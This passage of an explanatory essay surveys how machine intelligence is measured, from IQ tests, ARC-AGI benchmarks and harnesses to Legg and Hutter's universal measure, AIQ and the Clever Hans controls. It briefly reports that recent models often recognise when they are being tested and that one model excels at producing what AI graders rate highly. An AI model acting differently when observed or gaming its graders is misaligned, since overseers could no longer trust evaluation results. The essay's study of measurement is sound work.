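Early results varied widely with the choice of test. Gizmag reported that a program by Claes Strannegård's group in Gothenburg had reached an IQ of 150 on non-verbal questions, while MIT Technology Review's *IQ test result advanced AI machine matches four year old child's score* (2015) described a different system that performed like a four-year-old. The two results are not comparable, because tests for children and adults have different questions and norms.

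Language models can attempt almost any written question, even if no programmer has prepared a procedure for it. The main worry is now contamination, which occurs when the test questions, or very similar ones, are in a model's training data. In April 2025 the journalist Maxim Lott, who tests models for his website Tracking AI, gave OpenAI's o3 two sets of matrix puzzles. The model scored 136 on a Mensa Norway test that anyone can find online and 116 on a test that had never been online. Contamination would explain the difference, but the second test may have been harder.

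Keeping the questions secret helps, but a developer can still train a model on thousands of similar ones. A person can also practise for an IQ test, though not on that scale.

### ARC-AGI and the efficiency of learning

The AI researcher François Chollet tried to design a test that rewards learning more than prior training. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at chess, the one that needed 100 games is more intelligent than the one that needed a million.

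François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles resemble the matrix questions in IQ tests. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. The transformation differs from puzzle to puzzle, and solving one should require only basic concepts such as objects and counting.

People can solve the puzzles without training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports scores of 97% and 98% for the two people who tried the private tasks in the first version. For the second version, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two of them solved it. A typical person could still score much lower than 100%, because a task that eight out of ten people failed would have qualified.

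Machines have now caught up with humans on both versions of ARC-AGI. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and the 2026 winner solved 91.25%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

Some of this progress may come from familiarity with the test format. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported in its 2025 analysis that models used the puzzles' standard colour codes in their reasoning though nobody had told them the codes. The models had evidently learned about the format in training. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard after training from scratch. Like the Perl program, it can presumably do little beyond the test it was built for.

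ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. A player has to discover what the controls do and even what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how the foundation scored each level at launch:

score = min[1, (human actions / machine actions)²]

The human baseline was the second-best result among ten first-time players. A machine earned no extra credit for using fewer actions than that player. If the player needed 10 actions and the machine needed 20, the machine would score 25%. A machine can therefore complete some levels slowly and still have a low total score. Every leading model scored below 1% at launch.

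The recordings of these failures were more informative than the scores. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's analysis of 160 runs by two models. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 identified within six steps that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but never inferred that it had to combine them to copy a picture. GPT-5.5 misidentified an unfamiliar game about key combinations as the arcade game Breakout and wasted moves as a result, which shows that knowledge from training can lower a score as well as inflate it.

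Six months after launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. In one configuration, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who finished them, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could solve the games.

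By this measure, the model learned the games more efficiently than a typical person. But Chollet's definition also takes prior knowledge into account, and the number of actions in a game does not measure how much a model has learned from its training data or how much computation it does between moves. ARC Prize does not consider the result proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and goals and are much simpler than the real world.

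### How much of the system takes the test

Models play ARC-AGI-3 through a harness, software that passes them information about the game and returns their moves. In the foundation's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With a second harness, it can also keep its hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the second.

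The harness can even change which model scores highest. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, but in the standard harness it scored 70.3%, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%. A tester therefore has to decide whether the subject is the model alone or the model together with its memory.

Chollet proposed a rule for this in response to an earlier dispute. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he would accept general-purpose settings available to every user, but not a harness that contains knowledge about the test. The distinction makes sense because Claude Opus 4.6, with a harness hand-made for one game, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Its success, like the Perl program's, depended on what people had built in.

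### Whether machine abilities go together

OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple puzzle games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this surprised OpenAI, because mathematicians who can settle a famous open problem can usually manage such games. Changing the settings raised the score to 38.3%, so the harness accounts for some of the discrepancy, but a person with that mathematical record would presumably have done far better.

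The ARC-AGI tests themselves can come apart. These are some of the results that ARC Prize had published by late November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 score almost the same on the first two tests but differ by about 70 points on the third. Different harnesses may explain part of the gap, but nobody could have predicted it from the models' scores on the static puzzles.

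Language models that do well on one test of ability tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, 2024) reports this pattern among 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, and a general factor fitted the results. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Ryan Burnell and colleagues, 2023) reports that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) explained the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks better than a single factor did. The two findings can both be true, since human abilities also form separate groups that correlate with one another.

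It is harder to say what the machine factor represents. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters tended to score higher on it, so it may partly reflect how much a developer spent on a model. Many publicly available models are also modified copies of a few originals, which makes them less independent than 591 people would be. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor represents intelligence or acquired knowledge.

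The correlations hold only for the kind of system sampled. Adding chess engines and pocket calculators would weaken them, because a calculator does arithmetic perfectly but can't read. An unfamiliar machine might resemble the calculator more than the language models, in which case its score on one test wouldn't predict its scores on the others. The same question arises when comparing animals within a species and between species.

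### Profiles of abilities

If a machine's abilities can differ this much, one solution is to report each of them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each worth up to 10% of the total. It takes these areas from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human abilities based partly on John Carroll's reanalysis of test scores.

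GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models are now old, but GPT-5's results show how a total can conceal a severe deficit. It received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A person with that profile would have severe amnesia. A person with typical abilities who is strong in one area is unlikely to have such a complete gap in another.

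Psychologists identified the ten areas by studying which abilities vary together in people, and a machine's abilities may group differently. For example, a system might store facts and procedures by the same mechanism, or have an ability for which no human test exists. The proposal is suited to comparing machines with an educated adult, which is its purpose, but it doesn't provide a neutral list of abilities for all systems.

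In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) of the Toronto company Evolutionairy AI propose measuring how a machine behaves as well as what it can do. Their profile, called a "Machine Mindprint", would cover traits such as how easily a user can talk the machine out of a correct answer and whether it distinguishes what it knows from what it has inferred. Testers would repeat the tests over time and in different situations, such as when a confident user asserts something false. They would also keep generating new questions, because developers could train a model on a fixed set.

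One trait in this profile, calibration, comes close to what a universal test needs. A system is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. This standard is the same for a weather forecaster and a language model, and it requires no norm group. However, the system must be able to express its confidence, which a crow or an ant colony can do only indirectly. Other traits, such as flattery, make sense only for a machine that talks to people. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin accept that they face the usual problems of psychological measurement, including construct validity. For example, a model may say "I may be wrong" whenever that seems appropriate and still be badly calibrated.

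### What the scores predict about real work

A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is useful at work. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the leading models were tied at 62 on Artificial Analysis's index of benchmark results, unless the tester ran Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting. Yet users' reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra were mostly negative.

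Mowshowitz's explanation is that the model can solve extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but struggles to work out what a user wants. This is one commentator's impression, not a controlled comparison, but it fits the design of most tests, which state the task clearly and have a definite answer, so they hardly measure how well a model understands an unclear request. Recent models also often recognise when they are being tested, which makes their results weaker evidence of how they ordinarily behave.

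There are still good reasons to give machines human tests. The tests take little effort to run, since a computer can ask thousands of questions with known answers and mark them immediately. Despite the title of their paper, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo consider some IQ tests much better than anything AI researchers had developed by 2012, and more informative than chess or the Turing Test. The correlations that Ilić and Gignac found among language models also mean that a model's score on one written test helps predict its scores on others.

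Human performance is also the right comparison for some practical questions. Someone who wants a machine to answer customers' letters needs to know whether it can read and write as well as the people who answer them now. Whether the machine is intelligent by some universal standard matters less. A reading test is a reasonable place to start, and the buyer can then check whether it predicted the machine's performance by giving the machine a sample of real letters to answer.

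A scientist who finds an unfamiliar machine has no particular job in mind and no group of similar machines to compare it with. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that the difficulty of the questions would then have to be defined mathematically, such as by the length of the shortest program that generates a series, instead of by how many people answer them correctly.

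## Intelligence scores built from random programs

Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, trace the idea of measuring difficulty by program length to 1997, when David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed that a machine taking the Turing Test should also have to find patterns in data and use them to compress it. Dowe and Hájek were partly answering the philosopher John Searle, who had imagined a man who understands no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. They thought finding patterns was necessary for intelligence, though possibly not sufficient.

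### From compression to the C-test

To compress a text well, a program has to predict it. If the program gives the next character a probability *p*, an ideal code for that character takes −log₂ *p* bits. A character with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/32 takes 5. Legg and Hutter reported in 2007 that the best compressors needed about 1.5 bits per character of English. People needed about 1, because they could also use their knowledge of the world to predict the text. Language models are trained on almost the same task, predicting what comes next in a text.

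A compression score on English text still favours subjects that know English. In 1998, Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado avoided most of this problem with the C-test, a set of letter series whose difficulty comes from a calculation. Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, so they used a variant by the computer scientist Leonid Levin that also charges for running time:

Kt(x) = min over programs p that print x of [length of p + log₂ (number of steps p takes)]

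For example, a 10-bit program that runs for about a million (2²⁰) steps has a total of 30 (10 + 20), and a 25-bit program that finishes in 16 (2⁴) steps has a total of 29 (25 + 4). A computer can find the program with the lowest total by trying them all, because it can abandon any program that has run too long to have the lowest total. But the search is slow. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it took over 2 trillion program runs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

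The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It alternates between two simpler series. One is a, z, y, x, which runs backwards through the alphabet, and the other is a, c, e, which skips every other letter, so the next letter is g.

Any finite series has many possible continuations. The obvious next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58. By Occam's razor, we prefer 10 because its rule is simpler. The C-test uses only series whose best explanation is clearly simpler than any rival. This makes the answers harder to dispute and less sensitive to the choice of reference machine.

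People's scores on the C-test correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. The C-test's inventors had hoped to give it to other kinds of subjects too, but Sanghi and Dowe's small program then showed how well a special-purpose procedure could do on such questions. The test also doesn't measure how a subject gets information. Someone continuing a series never has to decide what to try next, or give up a small reward now to get a larger one later.

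### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter replaced the series with environments that respond to the agent being tested. In each cycle, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

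Their score for an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ over μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, which measures its success there. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so one environment of 10 bits counts as much as 1,024 environments of 20 bits.

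The weights must be unequal because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because it rewards agents for using Occam's razor. An agent that assumes the simplest explanation of what it has seen will sometimes be wrong, but it will be right in the environments that carry the most weight.

An environment's weight depends on its complexity, which can differ from its difficulty. For example, an environment might produce very complicated observations but give the full reward whatever the agent does. Every agent would succeed in it, but it would have a low weight because its K is high.

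Legg and Hutter compared several imaginary agents to show that the measure ranks them sensibly. An agent that acts at random does badly because it can't exploit even the simplest regularity. Deep Blue plays chess superbly but scores very low, since chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. An agent that keeps a table of the average reward after each observation and action does better than both, but it fails in an environment that gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one. An agent with a slightly longer memory can master that environment. Another environment contains a playground slide. The agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, but climbing brings no reward until it slides back down, so only an agent that looks two steps ahead will climb deliberately.

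AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, is at the top of the scale. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives the simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It can't be built, because it would have to calculate K.

The measure does not depend on how an agent works. Block's imaginary machine with a stored reply for everything would count as intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments, and Legg and Hutter accept this. They also reject definitions that include efficient use of resources. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Chollet's definition, by contrast, depends on how efficiently a system learns. The two definitions partly agree in practice, because an agent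 that needs less experience to learn starts collecting rewards sooner, so it tends to score higher on Legg and Hutter's measure.

The formula takes agency for granted. The environment defines the goal by handing out rewards, and the agent is supposed to want them. An unfamiliar system may be pursuing something else, in which case a low score would say little about its intelligence. (Researchers who infer unknown goals from behaviour can use a similar weighting, with simpler goals counting for more.)

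### Sampling environments at random

Nobody can calculate Υ, but the formula suggests a way to estimate it. If a computer writes a program by choosing bits at random, it produces a particular program of *l* bits with probability 2^(−*l*). Short programs are common in a random sample, so a plain average over the sample already gives simple environments more weight. Legg and Veness turned this into a working test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

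They wrote the environments in BF, a programming language with just eight symbols, such as "move one cell to the right" and "add one to this cell". Almost any string of these symbols is a valid program, which makes it easy to sample. They also added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. The test works as follows:

1. Generate random symbols until the symbol that marks the end of a program comes up.
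2. Remove pointless code, such as a step right followed at once by a step left, and discard programs that never read input or never write output.
3. In each cycle, give the program the agent's recent actions and run it. The first symbol it writes becomes the reward, scaled to lie between −100 and 100, and the next becomes the observation.
4. Discard the program if it takes more than 1,000 computation steps in any cycle.
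5. Run the program a second time with all its rewards negated.
6. Average the agent's reward over all the programs and both runs.

The limit in step 4 is necessary because no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. About 90% of the programs stayed within the limit.

Step 5 gives the scale a natural zero. Suppose an agent that acts at random earns 30 on average in some environment. With the rewards negated it earns −30, and the two cancel. Any agent whose actions don't depend on its rewards, such as one that always presses the same button, also scores zero. To score above zero, an agent has to act differently when the rewards change. A system that skilfully pursues its own goal and ignores the tester's rewards would therefore score zero.

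Legg and Veness tested six learning programs:

- Random chooses every action by chance.
- Freq ignores its observations and usually repeats the action that has paid best on average.
- Q(0) learns a value for each action in each situation.
- Q(λ) also passes credit back to earlier actions that led to a reward.
- HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, builds a model of the environment and samples possible futures before it acts.

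They used 10,000 samples for each agent except MC-AIXI, which needed too much computation. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the scores rose in the order of the list, from zero for Random to the highest score for MC-AIXI. Shorter episodes lowered the scores because the agents had less time to learn. The other agents kept their order, but MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model took longer to learn. A ranking at one episode length may therefore not hold at another.

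The researchers also varied MC-AIXI's settings. It scored higher the more futures it sampled before each action. A longer memory helped only up to a point, although longer episodes might have changed that.

These results match what Legg and Veness already believed about which programs were more intelligent, which is encouraging but weak evidence that AIQ measures intelligence. They acknowledge that no experiment can show that an intelligence test is correct.

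### One test for very different subjects

A sample that favours short programs contains many trivial environments. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues point out that an environment with a complexity of 1 bit would come up half the time. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes a similar objection to Legg and Hutter's formula. The score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. An agent that solves every environment below 20 bits and none above would score very well, and it isn't clear that it should beat an agent that does reasonably well in all environments.

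In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed the anytime universal test. The tester can stop it at any time and still get a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. The test adapts the complexity of the environments to the subject, so that the subject doesn't spend all its time on tasks that are too hard or too easy for it.

It also requires that rewards in each environment lie between −1 and 1, that an agent acting at random should average zero, and that the subject's actions can always affect its later rewards. The last condition excludes environments that give every subject the same rewards, which can't be used to distinguish between subjects, and those in which one mistake makes all later actions irrelevant.

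Λone, a simplified prototype, uses a space of three to nine cells joined by one-way connections. Its designers avoided an ordinary grid because people and many animals have an inborn sense of direction, and a programmer could easily build one into a machine. Two moving objects called Good and Evil repeat the same sequence of moves. The subject gains a reward when it lands on the same cell as Good and loses one when it lands on the same cell as Evil. To do well, it must learn which is which and predict where Good will go next. Random play averages zero because Good and Evil behave alike.

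Every subject can be tested in the same environments, but different kinds of subject need different interfaces. A program can receive a reward as a number and act within a fraction of a second, while a person needs a few seconds and something to look at. Food would motivate an animal only until it was full. The people who took Λone saw coloured squares with neutral symbols for Good and Evil, because a skull and crossbones would have revealed which was Evil. A green circle with an upward arrow indicated a gain, and a red circle with a downward arrow indicated a loss. Insa Cabrera (2011) explains in his master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, that he hid the running total because a bad score might discourage one person and motivate another.

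Insa Cabrera also adapted the environment's observations for the machine, rewriting them as short codes because he found the raw form unsuitable for the learning program he wanted to test. The code 101|000|010, for example, means that Good and the subject are in the first cell, the second cell is empty and Evil is in the third. It is hard to say whether such codes help a program more or less than a green arrow helps a person.

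### People against Q-learning

The program was Q-learning, a standard method from the 1980s. It keeps a table with an estimated value, Q(s, a), for taking each action a in each situation s. After every step, it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α determines how far the entry moves, and γ determines how much weight later rewards get.

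Insa Cabrera first checked that the test gave sensible results for machines. In one environment with eight cells, random play averaged zero after 10,000 steps. A simple agent that moved to Good's current cell whenever it could averaged about 0.5, and Q-learning about 0.63. An "oracle" that could see Good's next move averaged about 0.83. Over 300 environments, Q-learning's score fell as complexity rose, while the other agents' scores hardly changed. Q-learning also did worse when the other agents shared its space, because their positions multiplied the number of situations in its table even though they made no difference to the task.

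*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) tested 20 people and Q-learning in the same environments. The people were doctoral students and staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50. Each did seven exercises, which grew from three cells and 20 steps to nine cells and 80 steps and took about 20 minutes in all. They could see the whole space but were not told which symbol was Good.

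Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237. The difference was not statistically significant, and the reported statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.09 for Q-learning's advantage. The people may have been slightly better or somewhat worse, but they clearly did not have the large lead that the researchers would have expected. Both did worse in more complex environments, with a correlation between complexity and reward of −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for the people, who differed from one another and could carry what they learned from one exercise to the next.

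Insa-Cabrera and colleagues considered several explanations. They had chosen Q-learning's settings by trying 400 combinations on 1,000 random environments each, so the program was already well adapted to this kind of task, while the people had no such preparation. Good and Evil also never reacted to the subject, so social skills were of no use, and each exercise was new, so knowledge from earlier ones helped little. In their later paper, the researchers add that the environments were simple enough for Q-learning to represent in its table. This simplicity can't be the whole explanation, because nine cells allow 648 possible arrangements of Good, Evil and the subject (9 × 8 × 9), and 80 steps are too few to visit most of them.

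Longer exercises might not have helped the people either. They found some of the patterns very difficult, while Q-learning usually needs many steps to reach its best performance. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

The scores did not show the real difference between Q-learning and people. The researchers didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was not general enough. They suspected that the main cause was the choice of environments, because short random programs rarely produce a world in which a subject can build on what it knows, cooperate or compete.

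The researchers rejected the test because it did not rank people far above a simple program. That makes humans the yardstick again, although the test was meant to rank subjects without assuming the answer. Legg and Hutter had noted in 2007 that much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, so people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. The experiment can't show whether the test is wrong or people are less general than they suppose. But there is independent evidence against the test, because people can learn languages, trades and sciences that the simple program, a table of values, can't. A test that scores the two about the same must leave out many environments in which people would do better.

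### The choice of reference machine

Any score based on program length depends on the reference machine. Suppose that two agents do equally well everywhere except in environments A and B. Agent 1 earns 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B, and agent 2 earns 0.2 in A and 0.9 in B. On one reference machine, A has a complexity of 2 bits and B of 5 bits. These two environments then contribute the following amounts to the scores:

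Agent 1: 2⁻² × 0.9 + 2⁻⁵ × 0.2 ≈ 0.231

Agent 2: 2⁻² × 0.2 + 2⁻⁵ × 0.9 ≈ 0.078

On another machine, A takes 5 bits and B takes 2. Agent 2 now scores 0.231 and agent 1 scores 0.078, so their ranking has reversed even though neither agent has changed.

Changing the machine can alter Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. This limit is little help here because the constant is in the exponent of an environment's weight, so a constant of only 10 bits can change the weight by a factor of 1,024. The constant also matters most for short programs, which contribute most of an agent's score.

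*Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2011) showed that Legg and Hutter's measure can't be unbiased without some constraint on the reference machine. It also proved a "no free lunch" result for a version of the measure with finite machines. In such results, all agents do equally well on average if the environments are suitably balanced. For example, if left and right are equally likely to be rewarded whatever has happened before, no strategy has an advantage. Legg and Hutter had replied to an earlier objection of this kind that their environments do not have equal weights. That is a good reply, but it means that one agent scores higher than another only because of the weights, which come from the reference machine.

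*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how extreme the problem can be. For any computable policy, such as "always press left", there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward after the first deviation. Leike and Hutter showed that some reference machine gives this environment so much weight that all the ordinary environments together have only a small fraction, ε, of its weight.

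While AIXI keeps pressing left, its observations are the same in both cases, so it never learns that the threat is false. If it pressed right, it would get nothing in the punishing environment and at most 1 in the others. The expected reward would be at most

ε / (1 + ε)

With ε = 0.01, this is about 0.0099, so AIXI will press left for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. An AIXI designed for this machine can then behave almost exactly like a very poor policy and score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another machine's scale. Conversely, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine that sets the scale is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

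Their machines are deliberately perverse, so one reply is to require a natural machine. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's complexity, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) mentions choosing the machine with the fewest states. But researchers have not agreed on a uniquely natural machine. Even sensible languages favour some environments over others. Legg and Veness note that a language like Lisp would favour environments built from lists, while one like Prolog would favour those with logical rules.

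The practical tests avoid the most extreme cases. The anytime test excludes environments in which one mistake makes all later actions irrelevant, such as the punishing environment. In AIQ, "always press left" scores zero on any reference machine because the second run negates the rewards. Neither safeguard prevents the reversal in the example with A and B, since both agents may respond well to rewards.

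Legg and Veness therefore checked whether their results depended on details of BF. They changed the number of symbols on the tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, swapped the order of the reward and the observation, and raised the limit on computation. The results stayed qualitatively the same. BF was also the first machine they tried, so they had not searched for one that gave the expected order. This is fairly good evidence that small changes don't matter, but they tested only close variants of one language. Legg and Veness call their result a single data point and say that others should test different machines.

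If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment, it scores at least as high on every machine. The choice of machine can change the ranking only when each agent does better than the other in some environments, as with people and chess computers, or an octopus and a crow.

### Recent versions of AIQ

The name AIQ now covers quite different tests. The AIQ Benchmark in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) adapts the WAIS-IV, a widely used IQ test for adults. It includes 39 questions on algebraic reasoning and 184 vocabulary questions, which favour rare English words and so still apply a human standard. A program generates new questions to limit contamination, a problem that *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) also raises about IQ scores.

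Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, stay closer to Legg and Hutter's aim. They object that random programs rarely produce complex tasks, and that a developer can't learn what to improve from a score on a meaningless program. They start instead from existing tests, as the Animal-AI tests do by giving machines tasks from animal research. Pereyda and Holder then use mathematics to decide how much each test should count.

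The method treats each test as a point in space. The point's distance from the origin represents the test's complexity, and its distance from the other points represents how much the test differs from the others. The method then scales each point's distance from the origin by the agent's performance on that test, which ranges from 0 to 1. The agent's AIQ is the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains the origin and all the scaled points.

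Suppose two unrelated tests of complexity 1 are at right angles to each other. An agent that scores *p* on one and *q* on the other gets the area of a triangle, ½*pq*. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.125, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.045, although the average is the same. The measure penalises narrow ability much more than an average does. A near-copy of an existing test adds almost no area, so a developer can't raise the score by adding many similar tests. The measure also gives more weight to more complex tests, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula gives them less.

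To measure complexity, Pereyda and Holder train many neural networks of different sizes and find the smallest that reaches each level of performance. To measure how different two tests are, they train a system on mixtures of both. The tests are similar if the system performs on each mixture about as well as expected from its results on the separate tests. The measured distance between MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and itself was 0.00017, close to the correct value of zero. The distance between MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, was 0.018. The complexity measure correctly stayed the same when they copied all the images in MNIST, while a measure based on entropy rose with every copy.

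The researchers then tested agents on 16 versions of a game in which a cart balances a pole. Single-layer networks had a respectable average score, but their AIQ was almost zero because they did well only on the easier or less varied versions. In a comparison of five systems on three versions, the baseline system had the lowest average score but ranked higher on AIQ. This shows that the choice of score can change the ranking, but three closely related versions are too few to show which ranking is right.

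Pereyda and Holder acknowledge that these tests are small and easy for modern AI. In their method, the choice of learners plays the role of the reference machine. A test counts as complex if it is hard for small neural networks, and two tests count as similar if a particular learning system can handle them together. Pereyda and Holder accept that a different set of learners could change the distances between tests, and they leave a measure that doesn't depend on the learner for future work.

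## What animal testing shows about comparing species

Psychologists who study animals have spent more than a century testing subjects that can't follow instructions or explain their answers. They have had to find out by experiment whether a subject can perceive the task, whether it wants the reward, and whether a correct answer comes from the ability they meant to test. The most famous example of this last problem is a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

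### Clever Hans

In 1904, crowds in Berlin watched a horse called Hans answer questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked him to add two numbers, read a card or give the day of the week for a date. A commission that included a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo found no trickery. Von Osten was sincere, and Hans also answered some other questioners correctly.

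*Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the control that explained the horse's apparent ability to answer questions. Pfungst compared questions whose answers the questioner knew with questions whose answers nobody present knew. To test addition, for example, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that a tired or nervous horse would do badly in both.

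| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word | 100% of 14 | 0% of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 94% of 31 | 10% of 31 |

Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, and 6% of 35 when he couldn't. Pfungst watched von Osten closely and found the signal. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Other successful questioners made the same movements without realising it. Pfungst could get any answer he liked by making them deliberately, even without asking a question.

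Ordinary performances could not have revealed this, because a horse that calculates and a horse that watches its questioner both answer correctly when the questioner knows the answer. Pfungst had to create a situation in which the two explanations predicted different results, as the experimenter does by moving the speck's lamp.

The control also had to be strict. With an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, observers often couldn't tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. He was right 24% of the time when he definitely couldn't see the questioner and 72% of the time in the doubtful cases. Von Osten counted the doubtful cases as ones in which Hans couldn't see, so Hans appeared to be right about half the time without seeing the questioner.

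Hans had a remarkable ability to notice movements that human spectators missed, and he used it, rather than arithmetic, to earn bread and carrots. He showed that he relied on seeing these movements when he strained to see past the blinders and tore at his lines when anyone tried to tie him, which he had never done before. His high score on arithmetic questions lacked construct validity, but a test of his sensitivity to human posture would have given a valid high score.

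Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, concludes that nobody who knows the right answer should both ask the question and score the response. One person can prepare each trial without seeing the response, while another sees the response without knowing which one is correct. Equipment such as the Wisconsin General Test Apparatus, which dates from the 1930s, can also help by hiding the experimenter from the monkey while it chooses. In *Vocal usage learning and vocal comprehension learning in harbor seals*, the experimenter listened to white noise through headphones while a computer played a sound to the seal, so the experimenter didn't know which response was correct.

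Beran complained in 2012 that many researchers still neglected such controls. He cited an experiment in which handlers of dogs trained to find drugs or explosives reported more alerts at places where the handlers wrongly believed there was a scent. The handlers may have cued the dogs. They may also have seen what they expected to see, which can happen even if the animal does nothing different. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* describes this error as common in research generally.

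### Morgan's canon and the opposite error

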